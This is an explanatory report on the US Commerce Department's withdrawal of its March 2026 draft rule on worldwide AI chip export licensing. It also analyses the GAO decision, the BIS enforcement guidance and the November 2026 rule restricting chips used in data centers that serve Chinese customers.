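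This is indirect evidence that Kessler favored the draft's approach, but it doesn't show whether he agreed to the withdrawal or had to accept it. His prepared testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July covered penalties, tariffs and foreign software in cars, but not the draft.

David Sacks, an investor who served as Trump's AI adviser, had publicly taken a position similar to the unnamed White House official's. In September 2025 he wrote that chip companies "must be allowed to sell the American technology stack abroad", with security requirements, according to Inside Trade's *White House adviser* (2025). The similar wording doesn't identify him as the official who spoke to Axios, because "American stack" was a common phrase by then. Commerce also used "American tech stack" when it defended its plans on March 5.

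Sacks left the White House sometime in the first half of 2026 to join the president's council of science and technology advisers. His colleague Sriram Krishnan, another architect of the administration's AI agenda, stayed until at least mid-June. There is no known account of either man opposing the draft, though either could have.

### Did industry pressure stop the draft?

Chipmakers had a motive to oppose the draft and could do so privately. When companies complained about slow licenses, Kessler told them to call him, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg. William Reinsch, a former head of BIS, wrote in CSIS's *Management Matters* that a personal meeting with the under secretary had become the only reliable way to get action on an application. Executives could have raised the draft in these calls and meetings.

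No report describes such a conversation, though. The White House official objected the day the draft became public, so companies had little time to lobby against it after the news broke. They may have heard about the draft earlier, as the industry source who spoke to Axios apparently had. They had also spent more than a year criticizing the AI Diffusion Rule, and Trump's officials had adopted much of that criticism. Industry could therefore have influenced the decision without campaigning against this draft.

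### A preference for separate deals

Trump reportedly saw chip exports as leverage in talks with other countries. Separate deals let Washington ask each government for something different and keep the terms confidential, whereas all buyers can cite the same published rule. Officials who liked the Gulf deals might have seen no need to turn them into a regulation.

The draft would have preserved much of the administration's freedom to negotiate deals. Eastland reported that officials would have decided applications case by case and that approval would have depended partly on agreements between governments. The draft would also have given the United States leverage over more countries. Washington could already bargain with Saudi Arabia and the Emirates because chips for those countries needed a license. French and Japanese buyers generally needed none, so by dropping the draft the administration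 gave up a new way to put pressure on their governments. A preference for deals explains the withdrawal only if officials cared little about bargaining with allies, or thought that tariffs and other tools gave them enough leverage.

Trade talks had already led BIS to reverse one policy. In September 2025 it published the "affiliates rule", which extended restrictions on blacklisted companies to firms at least half owned by those companies. Days later, China cited the rule when it limited exports of rare earth magnets, and BIS suspended the rule for a year as part of a trade truce. Lutnick told a congressional hearing in April 2026 that the rule was "part of the balance of that full trade agreement", according to the Washington Examiner's *Lutnick says US isn’t sending China ‘best chips’ despite Chinese demand*. Trade talks are a less convincing explanation for the withdrawal of the March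 draft, because it reportedly left the controls on China alone, so Beijing had little reason to demand its withdrawal.

### Was it an ordinary pullback for revision?

The official's phrase "remains a draft" left open the possibility that Commerce would revise the text and try again. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), posted the day after the withdrawal, predicted a revised version "sooner rather than later" because the AI Action Plan was such a large part of the administration's agenda. Its author did not know why Commerce had withdrawn the rule.

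The draft relied on assurances from foreign governments, but several people told Bloomberg that the BIS office that had worked with allies on export controls was completely vacant. Reinsch wrote that the bureau's leaders had also limited staff travel to discuss policy with other countries. Reviewers in other departments could reasonably have asked who would negotiate with the foreign governments. It is not known whether they did, and Commerce already knew about the vacancies when it submitted the draft.

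The war with Iran had occupied top officials since late February, which may have made any dispute harder to settle. This could explain a delay, but Commerce could have left the draft under review until those officials had more time.

After the withdrawal, BIS still intended to issue an AI export control plan in 2026, according to MLex's July report *US Commerce hints at copper inclusions process, AI export control plan* (2026). Late that month, Warren complained in her letter to Lutnick and Kessler, published by the Senate Banking Committee, that BIS had yet to replace the AI Diffusion Rule. Commerce did not issue its next broad rule on AI chips until November 16. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) described that rule as adding scrutiny of sales to third-party data centers abroad, a much narrower aim than licensing exports worldwide.

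The eight-month gap and the narrower rule fit better with a disagreement about the basic design than with a need to correct details. If Commerce had needed only to correct details, it would probably have resubmitted the draft within weeks or a few months.

### The legal effect of the withdrawal

The withdrawal did not change anyone's legal duties. The draft never reached the Federal Register, so the budget office's record of the review has no publication date, BTW Media found. Under the rules Commerce was enforcing, Nvidia would not have needed a license to ship 5,000 GB300s to a Norwegian company on either March 12 or March 16. Existing licenses stayed valid, and companies that already needed a license still needed one.

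Nobody could have asked a court to block the draft or bring it back. In its May 2026 decision on the AI Diffusion Rule, GAO cited a federal appeals court's test from *Soundboard Association v. FTC* (2018). Under that test, an agency's action is final, and so open to challenge, only if it completes the agency's decision-making and has legal consequences. A draft that other departments are still reviewing does neither. Congress could not have voted the draft down under the Congressional Review Act either, because that act covers only rules that agencies have issued.

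Commerce could submit a new draft at any time, with the same terms or different ones. BTW Media reported that the federal regulatory agenda still listed the project under its old number, but with a note that BIS had merged the work into a related rulemaking.

The withdrawal also left the AI Diffusion Rule in the regulations. A company shipping large numbers of chips to a middle-tier country such as Portugal therefore still relied on Commerce's promise not to enforce that rule, which gave the company less security than a change in the law would have.

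### Two common errors

The draft that Commerce withdrew was the Trump administration's own and had never taken effect. Some accounts give the impression that the government revoked a rule that was in force. Tom's Hardware, for example, used "revokes" in its headline. A summary above the Transport Topics reprint confuses two texts by referring to the withdrawal of "a Biden-era proposal".

The 2023 license requirements and the January 2026 rule on China still applied to chip exports after the withdrawal. A separate rule from January 2025 also remained in effect, according to Miller & Chevalier. It requires additional checks and reports from companies that manufacture and package advanced chips. Tech Jack Solutions' *AI Chip Export Policy in Limbo* (2026) was therefore wrong to claim that US policy was in a "documented vacuum".

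Licensing continued after the withdrawal. On March 23, ten days later, Senators Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren urged Lutnick to pause and review all active licenses for advanced Nvidia chips bound for China and Southeast Asia, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Export Licenses Must Be Paused, Senators Tell Lutnick* (2026). Uncertainty was greatest for sales to countries where Commerce was not enforcing a license requirement. Companies could ship chips there but did not know whether a later rule would require a license for future orders.

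## What rules came after the withdrawal?

On March 16, 2026, three days after withdrawing the draft, Commerce called for proposals under the American AI Exports Program, which President Trump had ordered in July 2025. Groups of companies can propose packages that combine chips, data center equipment, models, security measures and applications for foreign markets. Commerce chooses which packages to support, and federal agencies can then help with loans, guarantees and diplomacy.

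Companies in the program still have to follow export controls. A group selling GB300s to a Japanese cloud company in April 2026 did not need a license, because Commerce was not enforcing a requirement for Japan. Under the draft, the group would have needed a license or an exemption.

### The GAO decision of May 12

After the withdrawal, companies still relied on Commerce's May 2025 announcement that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. In November 2025, Senator Warren had asked GAO whether that announcement counted as a rule under the Congressional Review Act. The act requires agencies to send each new rule to both houses of Congress and to GAO before it takes effect, and gives Congress 60 days to reject the rule by a special procedure.

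Commerce argued that it had only begun a longer process and told the public how it would use its discretion. GAO accepted this argument for repealing the AI Diffusion Rule, which Commerce had not yet done, but rejected it for the promise not to enforce the rule. Commerce had not invited comments on that promise or called it provisional, and had told its officials not to enforce the rule against anyone.

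The act exempts rules about an agency's own procedures if they don't substantially affect outsiders. GAO had applied this exemption to a Department of Education policy that eased student loan borrowers back into repayment. For a year, the department would not report missed payments to credit bureaus, but borrowers still owed the money and interest kept accruing. Commerce, by contrast, was acting as if the AI Diffusion Rule no longer existed. It had also told GAO that its decision would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties", which made it hard to argue that the decision didn't substantially affect outsiders.

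According to GAO, Commerce's promise not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule could not take effect until Commerce submitted it to Congress, and the rule remained legally in force. GAO's decision probably had little effect on daily trade, because GAO cannot order Commerce to enforce a rule. But it gave exporters another reason to want a formal repeal.

### The guidance of May 31

Commerce's promise not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide license requirement had also made it unclear whether an older requirement still applied. Since November 2023, exporters had needed a license to sell AI chips to foreign units of companies based in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. For the most powerful chips, the AI Diffusion Rule had moved this requirement into the same section of the regulations as the worldwide one.

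After the withdrawal, Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad still needed a license for advanced AI chips, according to BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). For example, a Chinese cloud company's subsidiary in Malaysia needed a license for GB300s, although a Malaysian-owned competitor did not.

BIS's guidance restricted new chip purchases more than the use of existing chips. Data center operators that otherwise complied with export rules could keep using and servicing their chips "until further notice". This included data centers that might have received chips without a valid license, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement*.

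It also dealt only with who received the chips, so a Chinese company that could not get a license for its own data center in Malaysia could still rent the same kind of chips from a Malaysian-owned one. BIS closed much of this gap in November.

In between, the Federal Register notice of July 14 loosened the controls on sales to the United Arab Emirates.

### The November 2026 rule

On November 16, 2026, BIS released an interim final rule, which was 132 pages long by Johnson's count. The Federal Register published it on November 19, and it took effect the same day. The public can comment until January 19, 2027. The rule refers to AI chips as "Super Intelligence (SI)" semiconductors, a term the administration had adopted that autumn.

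The rule requires licenses for exports to five more countries and for chips used in data centers with large customers from China and certain other countries. It also tightens the checks on chip manufacturers and repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

### Licenses for five more countries

Exporters now need a license to send AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The Bureau of Industry and Security says these countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Secretary of Commerce can add others after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. In principle, he could add enough countries to cover much of what the March draft would have covered.

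BIS also restored the license requirements that had applied to Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 before the AI Diffusion Rule, according to Morrison Foerster. BIS had to restore them because the Biden administration had replaced them with the worldwide requirement that BIS was repealing.

Exports to the five new countries need no license if the recipient or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters in the United States. Amazon could therefore bring 10,000 GB300s to Singapore without one, but a British or Singaporean competitor could not. According to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), the American companies must file monthly reports, but Morrison Foerster says this duty falls on whoever exports, re-exports or transfers the chips.

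The reports give BIS a record of where the chips went without making American companies wait for approval. The exclusion also gives those companies an advantage in Southeast Asia and Brazil. A customer in Jakarta that needs computing power quickly has a new reason to rent it from an American cloud company instead of a local one.

The new requirement addresses the method alleged in the Super Micro case. If a front company in one of the five countries orders servers, the exporter must now apply for a license before the first shipment. False applications and shipments through other countries remain possible.

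### Data centers with Chinese customers

For years, BIS did not treat renting out computing power as an export. It took this position in a 2009 advisory opinion and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

The November rule restricts such rentals by controlling the chips. A company needs a license to export, re-export or transfer AI chips anywhere in the world if it knows that they will be used in a data center that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. Under US export rules, "knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability, so a seller cannot avoid the requirement by ignoring obvious signs.

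The rule's text covers overseas data centers in any country that serve companies based in arms-embargoed countries, though Johnson described it as restricting sales to data centers in the embargoed countries themselves. It covers a data center in Norway with a large Chinese customer, but apparently not one in Texas, because the chips used there are not exported.

The control can also apply after the chips have arrived. Suppose a French company buys 5,000 GB300s for French customers and later decides to rent 300 of them to a Chinese developer. US export rules treat a new end use within the same country as a transfer, so the French company would need a license first. According to Morrison Foerster, the requirement applies even if the company that now has the chips had no part in the original sale. Building the chips into a foreign-made server does not remove the requirement either.

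Data centers that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days from November 19, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. Otherwise, they must stop or "face future export restrictions". Exporters have reported long waits for licenses, so an operator could apply promptly and still have no answer by the deadline.

BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. It argued these do not pose the same national security threat. A Chinese retailer could therefore rent thousands of GB300s in Malaysia to recommend products. But the same chips can train a language model, so the data center's operator would need a way to know what its customer was running.

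Morrison Foerster called some of BIS's statements about past data center projects with Chinese remote users "significant but contestable". The legal status of those projects matters because operators that relied on the 2009 and 2014 positions may face enforcement over services they had thought lawful.

### How much is 12 million TPP?

The threshold equals about 758 H100s or exactly 200 GB300s:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

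12,000,000 ÷ 60,000 = 200

Two hundred GB300s fill fewer than three racks and need a site of about 450 kilowatts.

Measured in GB300s, the new threshold is a fifth of the level below which the draft offered an exemption, and a thousandth of the draft's top level. But the draft's levels were reportedly based on the number of chips in an order, at a site or under one owner, whereas the November threshold is based on the computing power that a data center provides to particular customers. So a data center with 100,000 GB300s stays below the threshold if it rents only 150 of them to Chinese companies.

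The threshold allows everyday use and the training of smaller models. At 40 percent of their peak 8-bit speed, 200 GB300s would need about 290 days to perform 10^25 operations, the European Union's threshold for presumed systemic risk. They would need almost eight years to reach 10^26 operations, the level at which the AI Diffusion Rule controlled model weights.

Accounts of the rule differ slightly on whether the threshold applies to all customers combined or to each one separately. BIS's summary refers to computing power supplied to "companies", while Wiley describes computing power provided to "an entity". If a data center rents 100 GB300s to each of three unrelated Chinese companies, it provides 18 million TPP in total but only 6 million to each. The word "aggregate" in the threshold suggests that officials would use the total.

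TPP also measures speed rather than the amount of work done. Unless BIS averages use over time, renting 400 GB300s for a week exceeds the threshold, while renting 150 for a year does not, although the second customer gets almost 20 times as much computing. It will also take fewer chips to reach the threshold as chips get faster. If TPP per chip rose 3.8-fold again, about 53 chips would reach 12 million TPP.

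A Chinese company could try to stay under the threshold by renting 190 GB300s from each of ten data centers. BIS would count the sites together if they were linked, and separate sites would be poorly suited to training a single large model.

### Chips designed by foreign companies

The November rule also affects companies that make chips for others. Under an earlier rule, a manufacturer must presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data center chip unless one of several conditions is met. That presumption makes it harder for a Chinese company to get its own AI chip made abroad by describing it as something else.

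BIS has now reduced the ways to overcome this presumption when the chip's designer is in a place where AI chip exports require a license, or when the designer's ultimate parent company is based in certain countries. The change matters beyond China because those places now include Singapore and Malaysia. A legitimate designer in either country may have more trouble getting an ordinary processor made, even if it never buys an Nvidia chip.

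### The end of the AI Diffusion Rule

Eighteen months after Commerce announced that it would repeal the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS removed most of it, including several license exceptions and the control on model weights. American companies can therefore store the weights of their most advanced closed models in foreign data centers without the license the rule would have required, although other export controls may still apply.

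BIS kept two parts, according to Morrison Foerster: a license exception for chips used in manufacturing and related work, and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule, which covers AI chips made abroad. Commerce thus gave up the worldwide license requirement but kept the legal basis for imposing one. Without that reach, the new data center control would also miss many chips that never enter the United States.

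The repeal ended the AI Diffusion Rule going forward, but it did not clearly apply retroactively to companies that had shipped chips without the required licenses while the rule was legally in force. The government would find it hard to punish these companies after publicly promising not to enforce the rule, but until November that promise was their main protection.

The November rule has a different rulemaking number from the draft, 0694-AK50. BIS had merged the older project into a related rulemaking, which may be the November rule, since that rule carried out the repeal that the draft was meant to include.

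### Who wrote the rule?

BIS issued the rule, but according to its press release, the National Security Council and the Treasury Department had both ordered the rule and written it (BIS, 2026). A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan's publication, The Next Web, that they had never seen BIS issue a rule it had not written.

BIS did not explain the arrangement. The White House had objected to Commerce's March draft, so it may have given the work to officials it trusted more. BIS may also have wanted to make clear that it was not responsible for the contents. Companies that want changes must now send their comments to BIS, even though it says it did not write the text.

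The timing suggested a connection with a scandal at Nvidia. US authorities have investigated Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that was an official Nvidia partner, on suspicion of helping China obtain restricted chips. The NPR story *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reported that Megaspeed was also suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips.

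In November, news organizations reported that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had had a relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. US authorities had concluded that she was a Chinese intelligence asset, which Beijing denies. Jensen Huang resigned on November 12, and the chief financial officer, Colette Kress, became interim chief executive, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in big blow to AI boom* (2026), a reprinted Reuters story. President Trump said Jensen Huang had told him he did not know she was a spy.

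BIS released the rule four days later. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called it the first policy response to the scandal. The plan predated the scandal, though the scandal may have hastened the rule or made it stricter. On August 28, Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* cited a report by The Information that the administration was considering a rule on remote access through countries such as Thailand and Singapore, and that Commerce might share it with trade groups as early as September.

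### How Congress received it

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, welcomed the rule as "an important step in keeping chips out of ill-intentioned hands". In the committee's statement, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), he said China had exploited such loopholes for years.

Members of Congress were also trying to put stricter controls into law through the annual defense package. A law would be harder to undo than the November rule, which BIS can amend or repeal much as it repealed the AI Diffusion Rule.

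BIS also warned that it would watch for countries that tolerated evasion of the rule and might respond with import restrictions, new license requirements or a lower status in the US export control system. Under the draft, the US would have sought security commitments from a buyer's government before a large sale, whereas under the November rule governments risk penalties if they fail to prevent evasion.

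### What survived from the March draft

| Question | The draft, as reported | The November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Where do exporters need a license? | Virtually everywhere | In the countries on the restored list and five more; elsewhere, mainly for Chinese-owned buyers and data centers with large customers from arms-embargoed countries or Macau |
| What does the threshold count? | GB300s, probably by order, site or owner | Computing power provided to certain customers, in TPP |
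| How are American companies abroad treated? | They need licenses like other buyers | They need no license in the five new countries if exporters report the shipments |
| How does BIS get information? | Exporter monitoring for small buyers; possible visits and disclosure for larger ones | Checks on customers and their owners; reports on shipments to American companies |
| What is asked of foreign governments? | Security assurances for large orders | To prevent evasion or risk penalties |
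| Must buyers invest in the United States? | Possibly, above 200,000 chips | No such condition in BIS's summary |

Commerce later adopted narrower versions of two of the draft's ideas. It extended license requirements beyond the old list of countries, but to five more countries rather than all of them. It also kept a threshold based on the amount of computing power. The March draft would have placed more conditions on any buyer with a larger order, while in November the amount mattered mainly if the computing power was for companies from China and the other listed places.

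The November rule does not include worldwide licensing or matching investment, and for most buyers it is much lighter than the draft. Under it, the Dutch university that wants 800 GB300s, the Indian cloud company that wants 50,000 and the French company that wants 250,000 need no license, as long as they are not Chinese-owned and do not rent more than 12 million TPP to companies from the listed places. Their governments don't have to negotiate with Washington, and they don't have to build anything in the United States.

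The November rule may be stricter than the draft for small buyers in Southeast Asia. Under the March draft, a Malaysian company might have been able to buy 500 GB300s without a license if it accepted monitoring and software that kept the chips out of a larger cluster. Under the November rule, the exporter generally needs a license to ship it even one GB300.
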